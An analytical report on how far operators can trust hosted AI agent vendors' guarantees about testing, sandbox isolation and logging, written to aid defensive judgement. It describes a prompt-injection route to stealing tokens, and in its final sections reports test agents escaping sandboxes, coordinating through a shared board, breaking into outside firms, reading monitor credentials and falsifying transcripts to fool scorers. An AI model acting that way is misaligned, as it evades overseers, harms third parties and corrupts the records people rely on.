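# Trusting safety guarantees from the vendor that hosts your AI agents

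## Who runs what when a vendor hosts an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and call other companies' services, often for hours without a person approving each step. An organisation can build this software or rent it. If it rents, the company that supplies the model, called the vendor, usually also runs the program that drives the model and the machine that executes the agent's code, and keeps the record of what the agent did. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent, for its own work or for its customers, and is responsible for the results. In this report, a guarantee is any statement the vendor makes to the operator that a safety property holds, whether or not evidence or a contract supports it.

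Hosted agent services are new. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Claude Managed Agents as a public beta in April 2026, and OpenAI and Google sell comparable services. Writing for the security company Mint, Levi (2026) compared the public documentation of all three in *Managed Agent Platforms* and found that Anthropic publishes the most about its architecture, which makes its service the easiest to trace part by part.

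### Why operators rent

When Anthropic opened Claude to developers in 2023, a program sent in text and got text back. Anyone who wanted an agent had to write the loop that sent the model the task, ran whatever tool it requested, and fed the result back. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) lists further requirements for production use, including somewhere to run the code, a way for long jobs to survive a crash, a store for passwords, and a way to reconstruct what happened.

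Hosting removes that work at a low price. Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour of active running time, plus its normal rates for model use, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Managed Agents bring execution and control to AI agent workflows* (2026). An agent that ran nonstop would cost under $60 a month, excluding model use. One engineer at Sentry, which sells error-monitoring software, built an agent that writes a patch and proposes it to the customer. Anthropic says this took weeks instead of months. Rakuten deployed each of its specialist agents within about a week. These figures all come from Anthropic or from customers it features, so the size of the saving is uncertain, though it is easy to believe there is one.

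The vendor's staff also know things about the model that an operator would have to discover for itself. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks early as it neared the limit on how much text it could process at once. Anthropic's engineers therefore added resets to the harness, the software that calls the model, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, so the resets were no longer needed. An operator with its own harness would have had to notice both changes. For Claude Code, a related coding tool, Anthropic recommends hosting to most enterprises and, in *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*, tells the rest to plan for engineers to handle setup and maintenance.

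A vendor that keeps tuning the harness makes the system less stable for the operator, because it changes what the operator tried out last month. Anthropic said at launch that behaviour may change between releases, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches managed infrastructure for autonomous AI agents*.

### One task, from request to pull request

Suppose an operator wants an agent to fix a type error in a private GitHub repository and open a pull request, a proposed change that a person can review before merging. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* uses almost the same example.

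The operator first defines an agent by specifying its model, instructions and tools. The definition includes the address of GitHub's MCP server but no password. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to outside services.) The operator then creates an environment, a template that sets the software packages and network rules for the sandbox, the closed space where the agent's code runs. Finally, the operator starts a session, which is one run of the agent in that environment, and provides the repository's address and a GitHub access token.

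On Anthropic's side, the platform creates a fresh Linux container, uses the token to copy the repository into it, and adds the token to the copy's link back to GitHub. The operator sends the instruction. The harness passes it to Claude, and Claude requests a tool call, such as reading a file. The harness forwards the request to the sandbox through a deliberately narrow interface that takes a tool name and an input and returns a string of text. The harness then adds the string to the conversation and calls the model again. It writes each event to the session log, which is stored outside both the harness and the sandbox. If the container fails, the harness receives an error and can start another. If the harness crashes, a replacement reads the log and resumes from the last event.

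Once the model has a working edit, it commits the change and pushes a new branch. To open the pull request, it instead sends a request to a proxy, which looks up the right credential in a vault (Anthropic's credential store) and calls GitHub's MCP server itself. According to Anthropic, neither the sandbox nor the harness ever holds that credential.

Before adopting this separation, Anthropic kept the log, harness and sandbox in a single container, so code that Claude generated ran beside the credentials. An attacker who planted instructions in something the agent read (prompt injection) could steal the tokens just by getting the model to read its own environment, then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Narrower tokens would have helped, but the engineers were reluctant to assume limits on what an increasingly capable model could do with them, so they moved the tokens out of reach.

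It is a little unclear how well the GitHub token is kept out of the agent's reach. In the engineering account, the platform adds the token to the repository copy inside the sandbox, and the agent never handles it. In the June 2026 article, Anthropic places repository tokens in the vault, behind the proxy. The design may have changed, or one description may be imprecise. The difference matters because a token stored in an ordinary git link is readable in a configuration file. An operator can check by having the agent print that file.

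In the standard arrangement Anthropic runs every part in the table below.

| Part | Job in the task | What the operator sets | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the edits and the tool requests | Model choice, instructions | Its output |
| Harness | Calls the model, routes tool requests | Tools, approval rules | Only its effects |
| Sandbox | Holds the repository copy, runs commands | Packages, network rules | Command output, files |
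| Vault and proxy | Log in to GitHub's MCP server | Which credentials go in | Names and status, never the secrets |
| Session log | Stores the events | Deletion, export | Transcript and raw events |

The table does not include GitHub. The operator has its own account there, and GitHub keeps its own history of pushes and pull requests.

Operators can run the sandbox on their own machines while Anthropic keeps the agent loop, as Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes. On 12 November 2026 the company opened a private beta, announced in Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026), in which customers also run the harness, the credential store and the session history. Claude still runs outside the customer's network. Customers become responsible for patching and correct setup, as Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials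 in your environment* (2026) points out.

### The three guarantees

An operator who leaves the whole task with the vendor relies on three claims.

- **Testing:** the vendor, or someone on its behalf, examined the system and it behaved acceptably.
- **Isolation:** the agent can reach only what its settings permit.
- **Logging:** the record contains what the agent did.

Operators can test the agent on their own work. They can run it on twenty old bugs, read the patches, and repeat this when a new model comes out, as Anthropic expects customers to do. They have to trust the vendor's account of which tests it ran, on which combination of model and harness, how many failures it saw, and what it did about them. At launch, Anthropic reported that the service improved task success by up to 10 points over standard prompting loops in internal testing on generating structured files. An agent could score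 well on this measure of usefulness and still push to the wrong repository.

Anthropic warns in *Cloud environment setup* that "model behavior is not a security control," because the agent can act on outside sites in ways nobody requested, including trying another way after a site blocks it. The company advises using network settings and approval rules to limit the agent. So even an operator who accepts the testing guarantee still needs to isolate the agent.

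An operator can test isolation only in part. With restricted networking, a web request from the sandbox to a forbidden host returns an error that names the host, so the operator can have the agent try a few forbidden addresses and check that they fail. This shows that those routes were closed at that moment, but not that every route was closed or that the separation between customers' containers would withstand a determined attack. The vault is harder to examine from outside. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes secrets as write-only, meaning that the service never returns them in its responses, and an operator can confirm that much. The operator has to trust Anthropic about who inside the company can read the secrets and whether the proxy releases them only when it should.

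Logging looks the most transparent of these claims because the operator can read the log. Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* describes a viewer with the full transcript, each tool call with its input and result, and every raw event in the order the server sent it. The operator can also export session traces to its own monitoring system through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data. But the vendor's harness writes the log, so the vendor's software is recording its own actions, and the operator cannot see any event left out. Anthropic describes the log as append-only, which an operator cannot confirm by reading it through the vendor's own viewer.

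Even an accurate log can leave out detail. The sandbox returns one string per call, so a script that opened twenty network connections would appear as one command followed by whatever the script printed. Summary figures can also mislead. The usage report's counter for fetched web pages always reads zero, because Anthropic does not charge for fetches and so does not meter them. An operator who treated that counter as an activity record would conclude that the agent had never opened a web page.

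The operator can check the session log against GitHub's separate history. If the log shows one push and GitHub shows two, something is wrong with the log or with how the token is held. This comparison works only for actions that leave a trace in a system the operator can read without the vendor's help, so it would not reveal a file sent to a stranger's server.

### Shared responsibility and the weight of defaults

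Cloud companies have long divided security duties with their customers, an arrangement they call "shared responsibility". The host secures the systems it runs, and customers secure what they put on those systems and how they configure them. Anthropic's *Security model* applies this idea to agents. In every environment, Anthropic is responsible for the integrity of sessions and work queues, isolation between customers, and what it calls "agent-context minimization". Most of the page concerns operators who run their own sandboxes. These operators are responsible for the sandbox image, outbound network rules, keys, each tool's permissions, and data retention. Anthropic does not inspect their images and says it could not detect a compromised one.

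An operator on the fully hosted service is responsible for less, but it still chooses the network rules, the approval rules and what a GitHub token can do. It also decides who in the company holds an API key, the code that authorises a program to use the service. Anyone with a key for a given workspace can start a session that uses the logins stored there. The operator also has to keep its own records of an environment's settings, because Anthropic keeps no versions of them. If an engineer loosens the network rules on Tuesday and restores them on Thursday, only the operator's records will show which rules applied to Wednesday's sessions.

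Defaults matter because they apply whenever the operator forgets to choose a setting. According to Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*, an environment created through the API has unrestricted internet access by default, apart from a general safety blocklist, while one created through Claude Studio has limited access. Anthropic's *Permission policies* explains that built-in tools, including the shell, run without confirmation by default, while MCP tools require it. In the repository task, the agent can therefore push its branch from the shell without approval, but the session pauses for approval before the agent opens a pull request through MCP, even though the push is arguably the riskier step.

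Together, the API defaults let the agent run any command and send anything in its sandbox to almost any host without pausing. Anthropic warns of this danger and recommends limited networking unless the agent must reach sites that can't be listed in advance. Under the shared-responsibility split, the operator would be responsible for such a leak, even though Anthropic chose the defaults.

Some settings that appear to be under the operator's control also depend on the vendor's decisions. When an operator restricts the network but allows package managers, the sandbox can reach a list of registries and code hosts, including GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, and Anthropic can change that list. With the approval setting `auto`, Anthropic's server decides whether to run each call, deny it, or pause for a person. The log shows the outcome and, for a denial or a pause, a brief reason code such as `high_risk`,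 but not how the server reached its decision. The operator cannot override a denial. If the operator relays messages from its own customers, the server treats them as the operator's wishes and may allow a call that it would otherwise have refused.

### What Google and OpenAI document

Google runs the harness, which it calls Antigravity, and a Linux sandbox with a shell and a file system. According to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*, the sandbox has no outside access until the operator lists permitted domains, so an operator who configures nothing is considerably less exposed than through Anthropic's API. When the operator attaches cloud storage, the sandbox gets a token limited to the specified directories and no general credentials for the rest of the project. Google separates runs less strictly than Anthropic, which gives each session its own container.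 Several Google agents share one environment if the operator passes the same identifier, and the environment lasts for seven days after the last interaction. For records, Levi found logs, step-by-step traces and tool-level views, but the observability product was still in preview in July 2026.

OpenAI's Workspace Agents are part of ChatGPT, and the documentation Levi reviewed focuses on who may build an agent, who may publish it, and whose login it uses. An agent can act through the account of whoever runs it or through one shared connection, but in Slack every connected app must use a shared connection. A colleague who can trigger the agent in Slack may therefore be able to act with permissions that are not their own. Actions that change data require approval by default. Administrators can see each agent's configuration and runs through a Compliance API, and they can suspend agents.

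OpenAI had published comparatively little about the sandbox. Its Codex cloud agents, built for programming, have no internet access at runtime by default. Workspace Agents run on Codex, but Levi found no statement that the same default applies to them. These findings date from July, and vendor documentation changes quickly. For example, Levi also reported that Anthropic's network restrictions did not cover its web search and web fetch tools, but Anthropic now documents that the restrictions cover both tools under limited networking. An operator planning to give OpenAI's agent the repository task would be wise to have OpenAI confirm the network default in writing first.

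## Conflict of interest: how much a vendor's word should count

Suppose OpenAI confirms in writing that its Workspace Agents have no internet access by default. OpenAI knows the system best, but it might also lose a sale by answering differently. The operator still has to decide how much the confirmation should raise its confidence.

A party reporting on safety has a conflict of interest if it gains from a favourable report. Every company that sells hosted agents has this conflict, because it runs the sandbox, describes it and charges for it. The term describes only the company's position, and its report may well be true.

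### How a sincere vendor can mislead

A vendor may give a false guarantee because it is lying, because its staff checked the property and made an honest mistake (perhaps using a test script that skipped the case that mattered), or because nobody there has checked. The operator can rarely tell which, since the wording on the web page is the same in each case.

A conflict of interest can lead a vendor to test too little even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose an engineer tests a sandbox in the week before launch. If she finds a hole, her colleagues will ask whether it is real and whether the repair can wait, but few of them will ask whether she looked hard enough if she finds nothing.

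Broad wording can also mislead. If Levi's July reading of Anthropic's network restrictions was right, an operator who assumed that "limited networking" applied to web search and web fetch would have been wrong, even if everything Anthropic wrote was true.

Corrections can also come late. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that a contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic found the break-ins only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI announced a similar incident. The break-ins happened in Anthropic's own testing, not in the service it sells. But if a customer had asked in June whether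 the test environments were cut off from the internet, an honest employee would presumably have said yes.

### A rule for updating on a claim

How far a claim should move the operator depends on how much likelier the vendor is to make it when it is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule puts this exactly:

*odds after the claim = odds before the claim × (chance of the claim if true ÷ chance of the claim if false)*

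The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the vendor is equally likely to make the claim whether or not the claim is true, so the operator learns nothing from hearing it.

An operator might start with an 80% probability that isolation holds (the prior), which is odds of 4 to 1. The operator guesses that the vendor would claim isolation 98% of the time if it held and 90% of the time if it did not, mostly because a vendor with a broken sandbox would not know it was broken. The likelihood ratio is 98 ÷ 90, or about 1.09, so the vendor's claim raises the odds to about 4.36 to 1, or a probability of about 81%.

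Out of 1,000 vendors like this one, 800 have sound isolation, and 784 of those claim it. The other 200 have unsound isolation, but 180 of them also claim it is sound. Of the 964 vendors making the claim, 784 are right.

Suppose an outside tester tries to break the sandbox, and a sound sandbox passes 95% of the time while an unsound one passes 30% of the time because testers miss some flaws. A pass is then about 3.2 times as likely from a sound sandbox as from an unsound one, so it raises the same 80% probability that the sandbox is sound to about 93%.

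| What the operator learns | Chance if isolation holds | Chance if it does not | Belief, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor claims isolation | 98% | 90% | 81% |
| Vendor makes no such claim | 2% | 10% | 44% |
| Outside test passes | 95% | 30% | 93% |
| Outside test fails | 5% | 70% | 22% |

These percentages are invented, and an operator would have to use its own. An audit that the vendor commissions should presumably count for more than the vendor's claim and less than the outside test.

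The 98% matters little by itself, because the result depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose a cautious vendor would publish a detailed account of its isolation tests 70% of the time if isolation held and 35% of the time if it did not. The ratio is 2, so reading the account raises the operator's belief that isolation holds to 89%. The operator should therefore look for statements that a vendor with a broken sandbox would struggle to make. Any vendor can write "enterprise-grade isolation". Stating that the sandbox refuses any request to an unlisted host is riskier, because a customer could show it to be false in an afternoon.

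Repeating a claim adds almost no evidence for it. If ten pages of a vendor's documentation repeat the isolation claim, they all rest on the same belief inside the same company, so the operator should count them once. If it treats each page as fresh evidence, its confidence in the claim will rise from 80% to 90% without good reason.

An operator can also trust a vendor a great deal while updating only slightly on its assurance. The operator might start out 97% confident because the vendor has run similar systems for years without a known breach. The rule only limits how much the vendor's own assurance should raise that figure.

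### The argument that vendors deserve trust

Someone who thinks 81% is too low could argue that vendors know more about their systems than anybody else, and that a public failure would drive away many customers, so vendors have strong reason to build good isolation and describe it accurately. If a vendor kept quiet because it had nothing good to report, customers would take the silence as bad news. Vendors would therefore lose business for withholding information as well as for making false claims, so on this argument the operator can take the vendor at its word.

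Vendors do know the most about their systems, within limits. Anthropic's engineers can read the harness code, attack the credential proxy from inside and compare failures across thousands of sessions, while an operator sees only its own account. But the break-ins show that this knowledge can arrive months late, and it helps the operator only if the vendor shares it or lets others look. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined the policies of seven leading AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outsiders who test their systems. Terms of service often prohibited such testing, and outsiders could not validate the companies' internal results because the companies did not release reproducible evaluations. Some policies may have changed since. Where such terms remain, vendors know the most partly because they restrict outside testing.

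The claim about lost customers is probably right for failures that customers can see. Operators notice when a hosted service goes down for a day or an agent deletes their files. But suppose a flaw lets one customer's agent read files in another customer's sandbox. The victim's agent still works normally, the bill is correct, and the session log shows nothing odd because it records only what the victim's own agent did. The victim never hears about the breach, so it can't respond by switching vendors.

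Suppose a leak between customers would cost the vendor $100 million in lost business if customers learned of it, and there is a one in twenty chance that they would. The expected loss is $5 million. If preventing the leak costs $8 million, a vendor concerned only with its reputation would not spend the money. The vendor may well do the work anyway, but conscience or fear of a lawsuit would then be protecting the operator, rather than concern for reputation.

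Even when customers learn of a failure, they may not blame the vendor. Under the shared-responsibility split, Anthropic can blame the operator for a leak through the network access that its API leaves open by default. And an operator that has built its work around one company's harness, credential store and log format cannot switch vendors in a week.

The July incidents offer evidence both for and against this premise. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Freedman and Hadfield write that the public knows of these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That seems too strong for OpenAI, since Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity and might have gone public itself. The claim fits Anthropic better. Nobody had detected the break-ins Anthropic disclosed when they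 happened, so a company that wanted to hide them would have had a fair chance of succeeding. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore evidence of candour, even if it was easier to make once OpenAI had gone first. Outsiders cannot count the incidents that companies found and kept to themselves, so these two disclosures cannot show how often vendors disclose.

### Why silence is hard to read

The claim about silence rests on a well-known result in economics. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, and Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) revisits the subject for a general audience of economists.

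Suppose that sellers' products have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller knows its score and can prove it at no cost. It may stay silent or be vague, but it cannot lie. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume a score of 50, so any seller above 50 would gain by revealing its score. Buyers would then expect the remaining sellers to average 25, and those above 25 would reveal their scores too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller has no reason to reveal its score. Buyers end up fully informed even though every seller acts purely out of self-interest.

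The rule against lying does not hold for hosted agents. A vendor that wrongly believes its sandbox is secure can publish the same claim as a vendor whose sandbox is secure, and the reader cannot tell them apart. The vendor with weak isolation therefore has no need to stay silent, and in the worked case it makes the claim 90% of the time. Silence would lower the operator's belief that the sandbox is secure to 44%, but operators will hardly ever see it.

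Unravelling also requires buyers to know that the seller has something to disclose. If half of the sellers in the example, chosen at random, had never measured their quality and couldn't prove that they hadn't, buyers couldn't tell whether a silent seller was hiding a low score or had no score at all. If *t* is the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, below which an informed seller stays silent, then *t* must equal the average quality of all silent sellers. This gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* is about 0.41. Every seller that knows it scores below 0.41 stays silent, and buyers treat all silent sellers, including the worst, as if they scored 0.41.

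Operators of hosted agents often have to interpret a vendor's silence. When Levi found no statement about the network default for OpenAI's Workspace Agents, that could have meant the network was open or just that the help page was unfinished. An operator can narrow the possibilities by asking whether anyone tested that web fetch obeys the list of permitted hosts, when they tested it, and what the result was. A vendor could have many innocent reasons for not publishing the answer, but fewer for refusing to give it to a paying customer.

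The disclosure argument works reasonably well for properties that customers can test themselves, such as whether the sandbox can reach a forbidden host. It is weakest for separation between customers and for who at the vendor can read stored secrets, where the operator has the least other evidence.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

To find out how much a conflict of interest distorts reports, someone has to take a second, independent measurement of the same thing. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this in the Indian state of Gujarat for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

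Industrial plants there with high pollution potential must file a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly $800, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

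The experiment covered 473 plants in two regions. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a reformed system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without notice. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more. Towards the end, the same colleges also checked plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

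Under the old system, 55.7% of the independent readings were within the legal limit, and auditors had falsely reported another 28.8% as within it. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over. Auditors had also placed 73% of their particulate readings just below the limit, where a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most.

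These figures allow a rough version of the updating calculation if we assume that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty. Auditors under the old system passed every clean reading and about 65% of dirty ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. A regulator who read "compliant" could be about 66% sure it was true, up from 56% beforehand. Auditors under the reform passed about 14% of dirty readings, a likelihood ratio of about 7, and their "compliant" reports were correct about 92% of the time.

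Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the reform, so honest firms joining the new scheme can't fully explain the difference. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Whether or not this was true of the Gujarat auditors, most of the false reporting stopped when their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant.

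The 29% figure does not apply to AI vendors. Many of these auditors were apparently making numbers up, in a market where the regulator barely read the reports. The experiment gives no reason to think that Anthropic or Google invents test results. The auditors also wanted a reputation for leniency, because the plants were their customers. A vendor's customers are the people relying on its claims, so protecting its reputation gives it a reason to be accurate wherever they can catch an error. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation should work better in markets with a few large firms, but say recent American experience suggests it is not enough without oversight.

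The vendor's position is worse in another respect. The Gujarat auditor was at least a separate company, whereas a vendor vouching for its own sandbox is more like the plant writing its own report. The vendor's claim is also harder to check, because an engineer can take a second sample from a boiler stack, but an operator has no comparable way to measure the separation between customers.

Two findings do seem to carry over. Formal penalties did little while nobody checked, and a modest chance of an unannounced check helped as part of a larger package. The researchers could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, re-measurement and bonuses. They also expected re-measurement to do little by itself while auditors still needed the plant to rehire them. An operator that copies only the spot checks should therefore not expect an 80% improvement.

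### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Drug research is a closer match for a vendor that runs competent tests and believes its own results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, compares company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Its 2017 update draws on 75 papers. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

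The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard checks of method, and the sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means hiding from participants or researchers who gets which treatment. An expert using the usual checklist would therefore have missed the bias.

Sponsors can get favourable results from sound methods by choosing what to test and what to publish. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* covers 157 trials from three leading medical journals. Industry-funded trials were more likely to compare the drug with a placebo or no treatment, which is easier to beat than a rival drug. The paper also lists selective publication and the choice of outcomes likely to look good as ways to get favourable results. A vendor has the same freedom. Anthropic chose both the task and the comparison when it reported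 that its hosted service improved task success over a standard prompting loop.

Companies may pay to test drugs they already have good reason to think will work, which would be an innocent explanation for much of the sponsorship gap. *Randomised trials in context* cites a study of 546 registered drug trials in which 85% of industry-sponsored trials had a favourable outcome, against 50% of government-sponsored ones. These raw counts cannot rule out that the government was testing drugs less likely to work.

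*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoided the problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. According to ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, and in one of the three with other funding. Three trials is very few, but the pattern held across Oostrom's data. Drug Discovery News reports that, overall, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Observable differences between the trials did not explain the gap. Publication bias, the tendency for unwelcome results to go unpublished, was an important part of it, and Oostrom suggests that registering trials in advance may help.

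It is less clear that sponsors also describe their results more favorably. Cochrane found, from six papers, that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies. But *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, which pools seven reports on 1,110 studies, found industry studies no more likely to describe their findings too favorably (ratio 1.08, interval 0.87 to 1.34). Reading a vendor's test results closely is therefore not enough, because the bias may be in which tests the vendor ran and which it published.

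An operator cannot use 1.27 as a likelihood ratio, because it compares sponsored studies with other studies and does not show how often a favourable finding is false. An isolation guarantee is also more like a claim that a drug does no harm than a claim that it works, and the Cochrane review included only four papers on harms. Its estimate for harms is 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship might make reports on harm more favourable, make them less favourable, or have no effect.

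My best guess is that the bias is at least as strong for AI vendors as for drug companies, because a drug company that wants its trial in a good journal has to satisfy reviewers, while a vendor can post its results directly on its website. Nobody has run the comparison that would settle this.

### Critics have something to sell too

Companies that sell independent testing, monitoring or access controls for agents profit when operators distrust vendors. For example, LayerLens' *The Company That Builds the Agent Should Not Grade Its Homework* argues that an evaluator's income should not depend on the models it evaluates, then recommends the company's own evaluation product, Stratix. LayerLens would publish that argument whether vendors' claims were mostly true or mostly false, so the warning by itself deserves about as little weight as a vendor's reassurance.

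The LayerLens article's summary states that platform companies have captured four of the six major independent evaluation firms, but the body names only two acquisitions, Promptfoo by OpenAI and Galileo by Cisco, and counts four firms as still independent. The discrepancy may be accidental, but the higher number helps sell Stratix. The acquisition of Promptfoo, which makes a widely used testing tool, is still worth knowing about, and an operator can confirm it without relying on LayerLens.

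Critics other than commercial sellers also have a stake. Freedman runs Fathom.org, and his article with Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins, urges Congress to pass a bill that would license outside verifiers. The Stanford researchers who want legal protection for independent testing do such testing themselves. Having an interest is not a reason to dismiss the critics' findings or Anthropic's documentation.

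Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight, whichever side makes them. Anthropic made such a statement when it admitted that it could not detect a compromised sandbox image. Suppose a vendor with that weakness would admit it 30% of the time, and a vendor without it would mistakenly report it 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 30, so an operator who had thought the weakness 20% likely should now put it at about 88%.

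## Shared failure: when isolation and logging depend on one company

A vendor's sandbox and log could fail together even if the vendor had nothing to gain from a favourable report. For example, a public laboratory might host agents free of charge and publish every fault it finds. If its sandbox leaked and its log missed the leak, the laboratory would have nothing to publish, and its customers would know no more than those of a company that kept quiet.

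A shared failure, which engineers usually call a common-cause failure, happens when one cause defeats two or more safeguards at once. For example, if the same file sets the sandbox's network rules and the list of events to log, an engineer who deploys the wrong version can open the network and turn off network logging at the same time. An attacker who steals an administrator's account can loosen the rules and then delete the log entries that recorded the change.

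A mistaken assumption is harder to spot. Engineers who believe a sandbox has no route to the internet have little reason to set an alarm for internet traffic, so if they are wrong, nobody is monitoring the route they missed.

Anthropic stores the session log outside the sandbox, but this helps less if an error or intruder is in the systems that manage both.

### The common-cause calculation

Suppose isolation fails in 2% of years and the log misses 5% of those failures. If the two safeguards are independent, the chance of an unnoticed failure in any year is 2% × 5%, or 0.1%. Now suppose that 30% of isolation failures have a cause that also blinds the log. The log misses all of those, and 5% of the rest:

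*chance of an unnoticed failure = 2% × (30% + 70% × 5%) = 0.67%*

That is nearly seven times higher, even though the sandbox and the log handle ordinary faults as well as before. Among 1,000 operators, about 20 would have an isolation failure in a year. One of those 20 would not find out about it if the safeguards were independent, compared with six or seven with the shared cause.

These percentages are invented, and an operator has no good way to measure the 30%. But changing one number at a time shows that the 30% matters a great deal.

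| Change | Chance of an unnoticed failure in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67% |
| Log misses 1% of ordinary failures instead of 5% | 0.61% |
| Isolation fails in 1% of years instead of 2% | 0.34% |
| Shared causes account for 10% of failures instead of 30% | 0.29% |

Even if a vendor made its log five times better at catching ordinary failures, the total number of unnoticed failures would barely fall, because most of them come from the shared cause.

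The shared cause also makes a clean log weaker evidence that isolation held. If the safeguards are independent and the log never raises a false alarm, a clean log is 20 times as likely when isolation held as when it failed. With the shared cause, it is only about three times as likely.

Operators also can't count on hearing about a problem from each other. If one vendor hosts all 1,000 of them, a single bad configuration could expose every one in the same week and keep all their logs from recording it.

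### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 began during internal tests with reduced safeguards, when models got internet access they should not have had. No customer had deployed the agents involved.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack known flaws in software. Agents in separate sandboxes found that they could leave each other messages on an internal service they all used. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

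| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Agents probed the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
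| 4–5 July | The shared service went down | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, and took it offline |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests, and agents reached the internet again within a day | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | It did not know whose model was responsible |
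| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
| 19 July | Agents took control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence and made the link |
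| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | The public learned whose models they were |

OpenAI made the link 12 days after its agents got back onto the internet, and about eight weeks after one of its teams first saw forbidden access. Hugging Face noticed first, even though it had no view into OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own monitoring data and describes reconstructing the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

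OpenAI's monitoring worked several times before the break-in, but people misread what it showed. The responders in June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not know in early July that it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue. One plausible reason is that strange traffic seemed normal during a hacking test. An operator estimating how often logging misses a failure should therefore include cases in which the log held the evidence but nobody understood it.

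The incident also shows how an escape can damage the record of the escape. On the afternoon of 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which was supposed to catch such agents and had raised its alert less than three hours earlier. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials, or say whether they could have silenced the tool with them.

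The agents also tampered with their own transcripts, mainly to fool the test's automatic scorer. METR found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. To use the most powerful method, an agent first had to escape its container. It could then run one command while its transcript showed another. METR saw only small, easily spotted trials but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a separate record, but OpenAI does not say that they do.

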